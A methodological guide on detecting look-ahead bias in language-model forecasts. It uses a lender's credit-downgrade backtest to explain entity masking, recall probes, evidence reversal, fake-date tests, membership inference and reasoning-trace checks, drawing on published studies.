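Even a carefully restricted input usually reveals which firm held the call and when. Masking replaces names, dates, figures or other identifying details with placeholders. If the remaining text does not reveal which firm, patient or clinical trial a record concerns, the model cannot use memorized information about that record's outcome.

A company's name alone can greatly change a model's output. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only share prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them for Chinese companies. With the real ticker included, the model described one stock as a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more. When they masked the tickers and left the numbers unchanged, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. Prices and volumes don't include a company's reputation, so the description must have come from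 training. That may be legitimate background knowledge, but the name could also lead the model to recall later events.

### Two masking procedures

The simpler procedure swaps each name for a code. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes it for tables of data:

1. List the columns that contain names, such as companies, tickers or genes.
2. Collect every distinct name from all the files, shuffle the list and give each name a code such as Company_042. The same company gets the same code everywhere, so the model can still connect a transcript with a table of debts.
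3. Look for details that reveal the identity indirectly, then rescale them, group them into ranges or drop them. Market value and sector together identify most of the largest companies.
4. Shuffle the data and write the prompt.
5. Send the masked version in a new conversation and compare the answer with the one for the unmasked version.

Software has to find the names in running text before it can mask them. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a small language model trained to recognise 18 types of entity, including people, organisations, dates and amounts of money. It replaced "Apple" with ORG_1 and "Tim Cook" with PERSON_1 throughout a transcript. On average, these entities made up 19% of the text.

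Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and colleagues (2025), in *Entity Neutering*, developed a more thorough procedure that also rewrites the text. Wu and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as follows:

1. The model receives the transcript along with the firm's name, ticker and industry. It replaces every company, person, place, product, industry term, date and number with a placeholder.
2. In a separate request, a model sees only the masked text and guesses the firm, industry and date. The text fails if the guessed name closely matches the real one or the guessed date is within seven days.
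3. If the text fails, the model paraphrases it, changing the sentence structure and any recognisable phrases.
4. A model guesses again. If the text still fails, a new round starts with more forceful instructions. After three rounds, the procedure keeps the last version even if the model can still identify it.

The model doing the rewriting is given the firm's name and may have been trained on text about what happened to the firm, so it could make an executive's warning about debt sound graver than it was. The lender should compare a sample of the rewritten passages with the originals.

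### Testing whether the model can still identify the record

The lender should send each masked input to the model it is testing and ask for the firm and date instead of a forecast. The prompt should require a best guess, because partial recognition can go undetected if the model is allowed to answer "unknown".

The share of correct guesses means little unless the lender compares it with the share expected by chance. The lender can estimate that share by checking each guess against the firm in another record picked at random. This accounts for a model that guesses Apple whenever it cannot identify the firm.

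Zhu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 200 masked payloads and ten models. The most successful model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. Picking five of the index's 300 stocks at random would succeed only about 1.7% of the time, though the paper describes the model's result as close to the random baseline. The model may have ruled out some stocks without recognising individual companies, for example by using how much prices moved. No model got both the stock and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time, which is better evidence that the mask worked.

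Results for text vary widely. Engelberg and colleagues masked more than 500,000 financial news articles and report that ChatGPT and other models then identified the firms no more often than chance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied the same approach to the opening remarks of earnings calls, and GPT-4o still recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the company, quarter and year of a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. The masked text of that call still mentioned design centers, a retail division and a recent change in tax law.

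Such details can identify a firm together even when none does alone. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) shows the opening of a 2015 call by the chip company AMD, with the names of the company and its executives removed. Many language models can still identify AMD because the text mentions a Financial Analyst Day on May 6 in New York. Greve and Sablica suggest swapping some details, such as the date and city, for similar ones from other companies' calls. This made firms harder to identify, but it puts false statements into the payload, which could be a problem if the model needs those details for its forecast.

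Automatic tools also miss names in unusual forms. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 tools on invented texts about people. The risk of re-identification was 44% when personal details appeared in a standard form and 69% when they appeared in a nonstandard form. Tools based on large language models handled unusual forms better, but most tools did little to mask details that a text only implied.

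The largest test on transcripts comes from Wu and colleagues, who masked 2,488 calls and asked GPT-4o-mini to identify them:

| Correctly identified | Placeholders only | Masked and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's name | 66.9% | 9.0% |
| Ticker | 53.9% | 9.1% |
| Industry | 50.6% | 44.0% |
| Date, within seven days | 6.0% | 2.8% |

Simple placeholders would not be enough for the lender. Even after paraphrasing, the model could often identify the industry, so if it also worked out the approximate date, it could still use leaked evidence such as the collapse of air travel in 2020. The low figures for dates are only partly reassuring, because all the calls took place after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff and the model had probably read nothing from those months that would help it date them. Calls from 2019 are likely to be easier to date. In the test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o gave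 the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's masked calls, most of which came from before its cutoff.

### Which records the model recognises

The identification rate can also depend on the outcome. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) compiled 9,000 profiles of start-up founders, mostly in the US, to test whether models can predict success. A founder counted as successful if the company was later sold or listed at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than that amount.

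They removed names, places and dates, replaced universities with their rank in an international league table, and gave the length of each job as a range of years. They also merged 314 industry labels into 61 groups. After each change, they asked models to identify founders, and kept the change only if it made identification harder without losing useful information. The results below are for 300 successful founders:

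| Version of the profiles | DeepSeek-R1, no search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 17.2% | 77.0% |
| Names of founders and institutions removed | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| Final version | 1.3% | 15.1% |

Removing the names accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Gemini could still find about one founder in seven by searching, which is another reason to keep search off.

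In smaller experiments, models were about three times less likely to identify unsuccessful founders than successful ones. Chen and colleagues removed any founder whom a model had identified at least twice. If the lender did the same, it might lose many of its best-known downgrades, and the remaining records would be less like the calls it wants to forecast.

A better use of the guesses is to compare the model's accuracy on the records it identified with its accuracy on the rest. Suppose it recognises 100 of the lender's 1,000 masked transcripts, and agencies downgraded 20 of those 100 firms and 80 of the other 900. If the forecast for every firm were its group's downgrade rate, the Brier score would be 0.160 for the recognised firms and 0.081 for the others. The raw scores are therefore not comparable, and the lender should measure how much the model improves on that baseline in each group.

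If the model beats the flat forecast only for firms it recognised, memory is a likely reason. But well-known firms might be easier to predict anyway. The lender can check this by splitting its clean records the same way. Equal improvement in both groups is weaker evidence against memory, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model can use remembered patterns about an industry or the economy without identifying the firm.

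Even an identification rate as low as 9% can matter, since a few half-remembered downgrades are enough to improve the average Brier score noticeably.

### What masking takes away besides memory

Masking can remove context that is needed to interpret a piece of news. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company announcing that it will lay off 10,000 employees. At a retailer close to bankruptcy, this suggests that the trouble is getting worse, but at a highly profitable technology company that is reorganising, investors may welcome it as good cost control. After masking, both announcements state only that FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees, so the model cannot distinguish the two cases.

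To measure this loss separately from memory, they used calls from November 2023 to December 2024. The stated cutoff for GPT-4o-mini is October 2023, so the model should not have learned the outcomes. The task was almost the lender's own: to estimate the probability that S&P would downgrade the firm within twelve months. Wu and colleagues then related the model's scores to the actual downgrades, adjusting for the firm's finances, industry and quarter. The table gives the increase in the probability of a downgrade that went with an increase of one standard deviation in the score:

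| Text the model read | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unmasked | 6.1 |
| Placeholders for all entities | 4.7 |
| Masked and paraphrased | 4.9 |
| Placeholders, but numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| Placeholders, but companies and people kept | 5.8 |
| Placeholders, but places kept | 4.9 |
| Placeholders, but other entities kept, such as products | 5.1 |

In a regression that included both the unmasked score and a fully masked score, only the unmasked score helped to predict downgrades. Placeholders also weakened the predictions of two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The size of the loss depends on the task. Placeholders cut the association with downgrades by 23%, but the association between a call's tone and the share price reaction by only 6%.

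Numbers and the names of companies and people seem to carry most of the lost information. They are also much more common than the other entities, which may explain part of the difference. Transcripts contain an average of 325 numbers and dates, compared with 31 places. Because the experiment treats dates as numbers, it does not show whether the lender could keep the financial figures and mask only the dates. Exact figures can also identify a firm, so ratios or rounded values may be a reasonable compromise.

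To find out how masking changes the model's judgment, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to assess each transcript on ten factors from S&P's own rating method, such as liquidity and competitive position. For each factor, the model gave a risk score and quoted the passage that best supported it. They then compared the quotes from the masked and unmasked versions and distinguished two effects:

- Evidence displacement occurs when the original passage drops out or the model cites a different one. For competitive position, the model kept the same passage in only 34% of cases after placeholder masking.
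- Interpretive distortion occurs when the model cites the same passage but gives it a different score. Masked passages generally got higher risk scores, by three to four percentage points for factors such as liquidity.

Finally, they divided the loss of predictive power between displacement and distortion. They built one combined score with only the evidence changed and another with only the interpretation changed. Each effect's contribution depends on which change comes first, so they averaged over both orders (a Shapley decomposition). Displacement accounted for about 41% of the loss and distortion for about 59%, under both masking procedures.

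These shares are probably imprecise because the loss being divided is small. With the ten-factor score, the regression's adjusted R² for downgrades fell from 22.6% to 21.8%. Some of the changes in quotes could also be ordinary variation between runs. The result is still useful to the lender because it suggests that preserving the key passages would not be enough, since the model also needs context to interpret them.

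### Separating lost information from lost memory

If the lender's Brier score gets worse after masking, the lender cannot treat the whole change as leakage. Engelberg and colleagues call the difference between unmasked and masked results an upper bound on the bias from later knowledge. This holds if masking keeps the model from using any of that knowledge and does not improve the forecasts in some other way. If the model still recognises some of the firms, part of the leakage remains in both scores and the difference does not include it.

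The lender can separate the two causes by masking clean records in the same way. The model has no memory of their outcomes to lose, so any worsening there comes from lost information. Suppose the average Brier scores are as follows:

| | Unmasked | Masked | Worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| Clean records | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.005 |

About 0.005 of the worsening on the old records is probably due to lost information, and the other 0.007 is an estimate of the effect of removing the model's memory. This assumes that lost information does equal damage to both sets, so the lender should match them by industry, firm size and downgrade rate. The estimate also needs a margin of error. If the standard errors of the two changes are 0.002 and 0.004, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0045, and 0.007 could easily be due to chance.

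Wu and colleagues also tested calls from the year before the cutoff, which allows a similar comparison. Among firms with calls in both periods, placeholders reduced the association with downgrades from 6.1 to 4.7 points for calls after the cutoff and from about 5.6 to 3.8 points for calls before it. The reductions of 1.4 and 1.8 points are nearly the same. Someone who had only the older calls might have attributed all 1.8 points to memory.

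GPT-4o-mini may still have remembered the earlier downgrades. The unmasked score was no more predictive before the cutoff than after it, but the standard error of that comparison was about 1.6 points. By the 2.8 rule, the test could reliably have detected only an increase of at least about 4.6 points, which is three-quarters of the whole association. The model's training data might also have included information about some of the later calls, since they took place before OpenAI finalized this version in July 2024.

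Wu and colleagues also offer a way to find the transcripts that masking has changed most, without using any outcomes. They put both scores on a common scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculate

gap = |masked score / ρ − unmasked score|,

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores, about 0.90 in their data. If a transcript scores 1.0 unmasked and 0.5 masked, its gap is |0.5/0.90 − 1.0| ≈ 0.44. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the association between the masked score and downgrades was 37% weaker with placeholders and 24% weaker with paraphrasing. On old records, a large gap could also mean that masking removed a memory, so the lender should use it to choose transcripts for closer reading.

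### The masked score as a conservative estimate

A lender without enough clean records might argue that the masked score is still useful as a lower limit, because a model that predicts downgrades well without the firms' names should do at least as well with them.

Wu and colleagues show that, for this to hold, the masked score must contain no useful information about the outcome beyond what the unmasked score contains, and neither score may rely on memory. The masked score's association with the outcome is then ρ times the unmasked score's, so it is always weaker. Their downgrade results fit the first condition, since the masked score added nothing once the regression included the unmasked one. The condition failed in their test on share prices, where the masked score still added information.

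Masking can also fail because a company's name misleads the model. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, call this the distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with how the model interprets the news. Within the training period, headlines with company names removed gave better predictions than the originals. A masked backtest would then overestimate how well the model will do on text that includes names.

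The lender should be careful about applying the argument to Brier scores, because Wu and colleagues' result concerns only how closely scores and downgrades move together. If masking makes the model more pessimistic, as it did for most of the ten factors, its Brier score could improve in a year with unusually many downgrades even though it is worse at telling weak firms from strong ones.

A poor masked score is hard to interpret, since the model may lack skill or the mask may have removed information it needed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore require the model to beat the baseline on a masked test before anyone draws conclusions from the result. If its masked forecasts pass, the lender could also mask this quarter's calls before sending them to the model. The backtest would then measure the system the lender plans to use, without assuming anything about how the model performs with names.

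## Testing for memory with altered inputs

Masking hides the firm and the date but keeps the evidence. The lender can also send the firm and the date without the evidence, or change the evidence or the date and see how this affects the forecast. These tests need only ordinary access to the model, because the lender sends different inputs and compares the answers. Search and other tools have to stay off during these tests.

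### Asking for the outcome

In a recall probe, the tester asks the model for a record's outcome without supplying the evidence. For a call on 24 October 2019, the lender would give the firm's name and ticker and ask whether S&P downgraded the firm between that day and 24 October 2020. The lender should offer the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", and tell the model to answer only from what it recalls.

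A model with no memory of the outcomes should nearly always answer "unknown". Nine in ten firms kept their ratings, so a correct "no" is weak evidence of memory, and the lender should look mainly at the "yes" answers. If the model answers "yes" for 30 of the 100 downgraded firms (30%) and for 18 of the other 900 (2%), its answers clearly contain information about which firms the agency downgraded.

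The model might still be guessing that financially weak firms were downgraded. To check, the lender can ask the same question about clean records. If the model answers "unknown" for nearly all of them, guessing looks less likely, but the model may have learned to decline questions about dates after its cutoff while still guessing about earlier ones. The lender should therefore repeat the test without the "unknown" option. If the model's answers then separate downgraded firms from the rest on the old records but not on comparable clean ones, memory is a better explanation than guessing.

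Some models remember a lot about past markets. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports an audit that tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on this knowledge. Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% on questions about prices to 92.9% on how markets reacted to particular events. Some of those reactions would be easy to guess, so the second figure probably overstates how much the models remember.

A probe that finds no sign of memory is harder to interpret. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) probed Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 published papers, and the model reported recalling 14 of them. The study also asked the model for each paper's main effect size, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. None of the values it recalled came within 0.20 of the original. If it gave one value for each of the 14 papers, the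 true rate of recall this accurate could still be as high as about 19%. The model could also have remembered that a treatment worked without remembering the effect's size.

*Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that a failed probe tests only one way of eliciting the information, so the model may still contain it. In Lopez-Lira and colleagues' experiment with GDP growth, for example, GPT-4o stopped answering for most quarters when they repeated an instruction, although its weights had not changed. The lender should try several wordings and report all of them, but the probe can still miss evidence leakage.

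### Relating recall to accuracy

A successful probe shows that the model has stored something, but not that it uses this in its forecasts. Gao and colleagues developed a test for both, based on their date-only questions to Llama-3.3-70B. From the probabilities of the model's one-word answers they calculated what they call lookahead propensity (LAP):

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is roughly the probability that the model does not answer "unknown". The difference P(up) − P(down) gives the direction of the recall. If the model gives "up" 0.5, "down" 0.2 and "unknown" 0.3, LAP is 0.7 and the difference is 0.3, toward "up". *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes LAP as based on Min-K%, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model, but the current version of LAP uses only the answer probabilities.

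Some hosted models return these probabilities. If the lender's model does not, the lender can ask each question many times and count the answers. If 12 of 20 answers are "unknown", LAP is about 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.11.

Gao and colleagues applied the measure to two tasks. In the first, the model read a news headline and predicted the direction of the next day's share price. In the second, it read the start of an earnings call and predicted the firm's capital spending two quarters later.

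| | Share prices | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Records before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average LAP before the cutoff | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| Share of records with LAP of at least 0.95 | about 23% | about 0.6% |
| Highest LAP after the cutoff | below 0.0001 | below 0.00001 |

The same model gave a definite answer far more often for share prices than for capital spending, so the lender has to measure the model's recall of rating changes, the outcome the lender is interested in.

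A high LAP does not mean that the recall is correct. Gao and colleagues found that the next day's return was 0.264 percentage points higher for each one-unit increase in the recall direction. The return was therefore only about half a point higher when the model recalled "up" with full confidence than when it recalled "down" with full confidence. Half of all daily returns in the sample were moves of more than about one point, so reliable recall would have produced a much larger gap, and many of the confident answers must have been wrong.

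The recall predicted returns in the half of the sample with the higher LAP. It had no significant effect in the other half, but the model nearly always answered "unknown" there, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the upper half.

To test whether the model uses what it has stored, they estimated this regression:

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (LAP × forecast) + error

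If β₃ is positive, the forecasts follow the outcomes more strongly on records where the model claims to recall more. Gao and colleagues derive this from a simple account of leakage:

forecast = honest forecast + γ × LAP × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and γ is the model's tendency to use what it remembers. The product γ × LAP plays the same role as w in Zhang and Stadie's convex pull, so this account splits w into what the model has stored (LAP) and how much it uses that memory (γ).

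| | Share prices | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the forecast when LAP is 0 (β₁) | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Added effect when LAP is 1 (β₃) | 0.162 | 0.512 |
| t-statistic of β₃ | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| t-statistic of β₃ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

The effects are in percentage points, and a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above about 2 is conventionally significant. Returns were 0.141 points higher for headlines read as favourable than for those read as neutral when LAP was 0, and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the forecast's effect by about 32% for share prices and 12% for capital spending.

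These results fit leakage, but volatility could also explain the share-price results. Average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when prices were unusually volatile. If news moved prices more that year, forecasts would appear more powerful on high-LAP records even without memory. The regression adjusts for each day's average return, but not for news having a larger effect on some days. Its formal justification assumes that the size of the surprises is unrelated to LAP.

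Gao and colleagues reply that if LAP merely reflected how much attention a firm received, β₃ should have stayed positive after the cutoff. But LAP is almost exactly zero for every later record, so it no longer measures attention either, and the regression has hardly any variation in LAP from which to estimate β₃. A better check would group the later records by each firm's average LAP before the cutoff. If forecasts were still more predictive for firms with high averages, attention would explain at least part of the result.

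The test can also miss the worst case. If the model remembered every outcome perfectly and relied completely on that memory, each forecast would equal its outcome, so outcomes would rise one for one with forecasts, as they also do without leakage. Gao and colleagues exclude this case, and they use the sign of β₃ to detect leakage, not to measure its size.

A positive β₃ also doesn't imply that the forecasts are worthless. For headlines, the forecast's overall effect was larger after the cutoff (0.436) than before it (0.209). For capital spending, the effect fell from 0.547 to 0.230, though the later sample covers calls from only three quarters.

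The model's confidence in its own forecast can't replace a recall probe. The two measure different things, since β₃ barely changed when Gao and colleagues added that confidence to the regression.

The lender has far fewer records. A t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so with 1,000 records the t-statistic for the share-price result would shrink from 3.64 to about 0.4. Downgrades may be less noisy than daily returns, but a regression on the lender's records could easily miss real leakage. The lender should still run the probe, because the list of firms whose downgrades the model recalls is useful by itself.

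### Removing the evidence in steps

Another approach keeps the forecasting question the same and gradually removes the evidence. Because the model cannot answer "unknown", the test can detect weak associations that a recall probe would miss.

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) applied this to 250 randomised trials of cancer treatments that seven major journals had published between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups and had a single primary endpoint, the result its investigators had chosen in advance as the main test of the treatment. Two people had already classified each trial as positive if it met that endpoint and negative if it did not. They classified 146 trials (58.4%) as positive.

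Windisch asked three commercial models to make the same classification in one word, without examples or search. They received the title and abstract, then only the title, and finally only the digital object identifier (DOI), a string of characters that identifies a publication. The table gives their accuracy:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
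| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A model that used only the supplied text should do no better when given a DOI than always answering "positive", which would give an accuracy of 0.584. All three models scored higher, but the 95% confidence interval for both Gemini and Claude (0.57 to 0.69) includes that baseline.

Looking at positive and negative trials separately gives a clearer answer. With only the DOI, GPT-5.2 answered "positive" for 76% of the positive trials and 45% of the negative ones. Gemini did so for 55% and 25%, and Claude for 63% and 37%. If a model had no information about the results, its two percentages would be about equal. The differences are 26 to 31 points, with a standard error of about 6, so all three models must have got some information about the results from the DOI.

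A pretrained model may predict a trial's result from its DOI without having memorized the result. A DOI can reveal the publisher, the journal and sometimes the year, and some journals may publish a larger share of positive trials than others. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing new ones with the same publisher and year. If accuracy stayed the same with invented DOIs, the models would be using these general patterns. If it fell to the baseline, they had probably memorized the individual trials. Another check would be to train a small conventional model on the journal and year, and compare its accuracy with that of the pretrained models.

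Some titles state the outcome, but that can explain only part of the models' accuracy on titles. When Windisch later reversed every trial's result, only 13 of the 250 titles needed editing. A model that got those 13 right and answered "positive" for all the others would have an accuracy of about 0.61. The models scored 0.79 to 0.88, so they must have used subtler clues in the titles or recognised some of the trials.

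The lender could send each record in three versions: with the full transcript, with only the firm's name, industry and date, and with only the ticker and date. A flat forecast of 0.1 is too weak a baseline for the shorter versions, because analysts in 2019 already knew which firms had a lot of debt. A forecast based on each firm's credit rating on the day of the call would be fairer. The lender should also repeat the test on clean records. If the model beats this baseline from the name and date alone on the old calls but not on the clean ones, and the two sets are otherwise similar, it has probably memorized something about the old outcomes.

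The lender cannot measure how much of the full result came from memory by subtracting one score from another. In Windisch's study, the model scored 0.63 with the DOI and 0.97 with the abstract, but this does not mean that memory supplied 0.63 of the 0.97. The abstract normally states the result, so a model that reads it correctly does not need memory. The same model might rely on memory much more if the text only hinted at the result.

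### Reversing the evidence

If the supplied text contradicts what the model remembers, its answer shows which of the two had more influence. Windisch edited all 250 abstracts so that positive trials became negative and negative ones positive, changing as little else as possible. Every abstract needed changes to its results and conclusions. The models then classified the edited versions, first without the original DOI and then with it. Here an answer counts as correct if it matches the reversed result:

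| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed title and abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the true DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A model that ignored the text and remembered every trial would have scored close to 0. The models almost always followed the text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored slightly higher on the altered abstracts than on the genuine ones, perhaps because the edits made some results more explicit. Windisch acknowledges that editing can leave such clues.

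Restoring the DOI lowered accuracy by about one percentage point (two or three trials) for both Gemini and Claude. Windisch interprets this as a sign that the identifiers occasionally compete with the text. That may be right, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and answers can vary between runs at the default settings used. Every wrong answer in this test also matches the trial's true result, so a model that misreads the text gives the same answer as one that remembers the trial. A tester could separate the two by running each version several times and adding the DOI of an unrelated trial as a control.

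Even a perfect score on the edited abstracts would not rule out memory in the lender's backtest, because the abstracts state the result outright, whereas an earnings call contains only weak evidence about a later downgrade. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of an event by a factor for each independent piece of evidence, shows why this difference matters.

Suppose that without memory the model would give a firm a 10% chance of a downgrade, which is odds of 1 to 9. A vague memory of the downgrade multiplies the odds by 9 and makes them even. The table shows the probability after the model reads one of two texts:

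| Text supplied | Factor | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agency kept the rating unchanged" | 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| A mildly worrying remark about debt | 2 | 18% | 67% |

In the first row, the model correctly follows the text in both cases, so a tester who sees only its yes-or-no answer would not detect the memory. In the second row, the same memory raises the forecast from 18% to 67%. Language models may not combine evidence this neatly, but strong evidence will hide a weak memory in any system that gives some weight to both.

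The lender should therefore reverse evidence about as strong as what its transcripts contain. It could change a passage in which executives report ample cash so that they expect to need new loans, or make the opposite change. It would then compare the forecasts from the original and altered transcripts. If the model has memorized that the agency downgraded the firm, good news should lower the forecast less than it does for a similar clean record. The two records should start from similar forecasts, because a probability of 0.02 cannot fall much.

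A weak response can have innocent causes. The model may have learned in training that the firm had been in financial trouble for years before 2019, or its prediction may be affected by a conflict between the edited passage and figures elsewhere in the transcript. The lender should change those figures to match the edit and have someone who has not seen the original check that the result reads naturally.

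### Changing the date

The lender can also change only the date and keep the evidence the same. A model without knowledge tied to the original date should then give much the same forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) built two tests on this idea in *Fake Date Tests*.

A model received three figures for the US economy and had to forecast one of them a year ahead: the lower bound of the central bank's interest rate, economic growth or inflation. In one example, the prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005 and included an instruction to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures supplied. A second prompt contained the same figures and instruction but gave the date as 15 February 2030.

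They did this for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, with three open-weight models: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. Because answers vary between runs, they collected 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its false counterpart. They then compared the two sets as follows:

1. For every possible value, calculate the share of forecasts at or below it in each set. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
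2. Mix the 200 forecasts, divide them at random into two sets of 100 and calculate the statistic again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
3. Count how often the random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.
4. Multiply the smallest p-value by 80 to allow for the number of dates (a Bonferroni correction).

All three models failed for all three variables, with corrected p-values of at most 0.008. A model fails if even one date out of 80 deviates, so this result alone gives little indication of how widespread the problem is. However, the forecasts differed visibly on many dates, especially around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020. For 2010 to 2012, the models forecast interest rates close to zero when given the real date, but often higher rates when given the false one.

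The test assumes that a date has no effect of its own. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the knowledge limit near the models' release and varying only later dates, up to 2035. Most forecasts changed little, but Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month. For the figures from February 2025, its growth and inflation forecasts varied about as much between future dates as between the real date and the false one. A tester should therefore change only the year. Refusals should be counted separately, because Qwen3 sometimes returned "0.0" or "N/A" when it classified the data as insufficient.

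Failing this test does not show that a model has memorized the outcome. For November 2008, the prompt told the models to use nothing from after November 2005. When given the real date, they treated the figures as the start of a recession, and Kimi-K2 often mentioned the financial stress and interest-rate cuts of the preceding months. This violated the instruction, but a forecaster in November 2008 would have known all of it. In a sample of the written answers for November 2008 and a date in 2021, the researchers found only a few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

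Their second test is closer to an ordinary backtest, because it lets the model use everything up to the forecast date. All three models failed it too. One of Qwen3's answers, dated 15 August 2008, referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which is clear leakage. But the models also used legitimate background, such as the 2020 pandemic when forecasting from May 2021, and the test cannot separate this from leakage. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that such background can also make a backtest misleading, because a model in live use has less and less information about current events as its training data age.

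Passing would not be proof either. If a model used later knowledge under both dates, its forecasts could match perfectly.

*HindsightBench* (2026) describes a more detailed test that needs only the model's answers. It separates the effects of the date, other details that reveal the period, and the data. It also checks whether changing the date changes which events the model recalls, for instance by labelling data from another period as September 2008. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six models from 2026 tested this way showed hindsight when they saw the date.

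The same audit estimated that the models' real cutoffs were three to six months earlier than their developers stated. If that is typical, testers who rely on stated cutoffs are often more careful than necessary. But these estimates mark the point where a model's recall becomes poor, and it may still know a few prominent facts from later months.

The lender could test for evidence leakage in a similar way. It would remove all years from a set of transcripts and send each one to the model twice, once dated October 2016 and once dated October 2019. The forecasts may legitimately differ somewhat because the economy changed between those dates. But if the later date raised the forecasts much more for airlines than for other firms, the model would probably be drawing on what happened in 2020, unless analysts in 2019 already had reasons to worry about airlines.

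Collecting 100 forecasts per version for 1,000 transcripts would take 200,000 requests. To make fewer requests, the lender could collect one forecast per version and compare the average change across industries. This would miss a memory that affects only a few firms, but it is well suited to detecting evidence leakage, which tends to shift forecasts for a whole industry.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

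A membership inference test is meant to determine whether a model trained on a particular text. Training on a text makes it more predictable to the model, so most of these tests measure the probability the model assigns to each token of the text. Some, such as Min-K%, use only the least likely tokens.

These tests require more access than the others because they need probabilities for the tokens of the transcript, while LAP needs them only for the model's answer. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, note that hosted models typically return only the text they generate, and propose a method that works from repeated samples of that text.

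Even with full access, the tests often fail on individual texts. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares random samples of the texts that the Pythia models had and had not yet processed at a point late in their first pass through the training data. The two samples do not differ in topic or date, which rules out a common source of false success. No test did significantly better than chance for any model size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Texts might still be easier to detect in larger models, or when they appear many times in the training data.

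Roy and colleagues found that such tests can appear to work when they do not. They calculated membership scores for seven models on questions about 50 large US companies, and tested whether the scores showed which models had trained on data from a given date. The raw scores seemed to show this well, with an AUROC of up to 0.99. But each model's scores had their own typical range, so they mostly reflected which model had produced them. After the researchers adjusted for this, the AUROC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about the same as guessing. They also withdrew an earlier claim that filtering forecasts by these scores improved investment returns.

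Tests on whole datasets do better. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) measures how predictable each text is to a model, first alone and then preceded by another text from the same dataset. The added text usually makes the original more predictable if the dataset is new to the model, but can make it less predictable if the model has already learned the dataset. The share of texts that become less predictable is the dataset's score, which separated datasets the models had trained on from others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%.

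Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that the model was trained on those particular texts. When they trained a model on part of a set of exam questions, the score also rose for the questions they had left out. Earnings calls follow a similar pattern, so a model trained on thousands of them might produce high scores for new ones too. The lender would have to compare its old calls with clean ones, and it would need an interface that gives token probabilities for the input text.

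Even a perfect membership test on the October 2019 transcript would not show the lender whether the model's forecast relied on knowledge of the downgrade. Training on the transcript does little harm, because the lender supplies it anyway. Testing the agency's announcement would be more relevant, but a negative result would not rule out training on other articles about the same event, and a positive result would not show that the model used the information in its forecast.

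## What reasoning traces can and cannot show

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. This text, or the provider's summary of it, is the reasoning trace. The lender can search it for facts from after the as-of date, and finding one shows that leakage occurred. Finding none is much weaker evidence that there was no leakage, because a model can use knowledge without writing it down.

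### What counts as proof

Suppose the trace for the call of 24 October 2019 includes the sentence "S&P cut the company to junk in April 2020", and S&P did so. Nobody could have known this in October 2019, and the model is very unlikely to have guessed the agency, month and new rating together. The sentence proves leakage on that record, whatever the other tests found. A specific statement about the wider world, such as that air travel collapsed in the spring of 2020, also proves evidence leakage.

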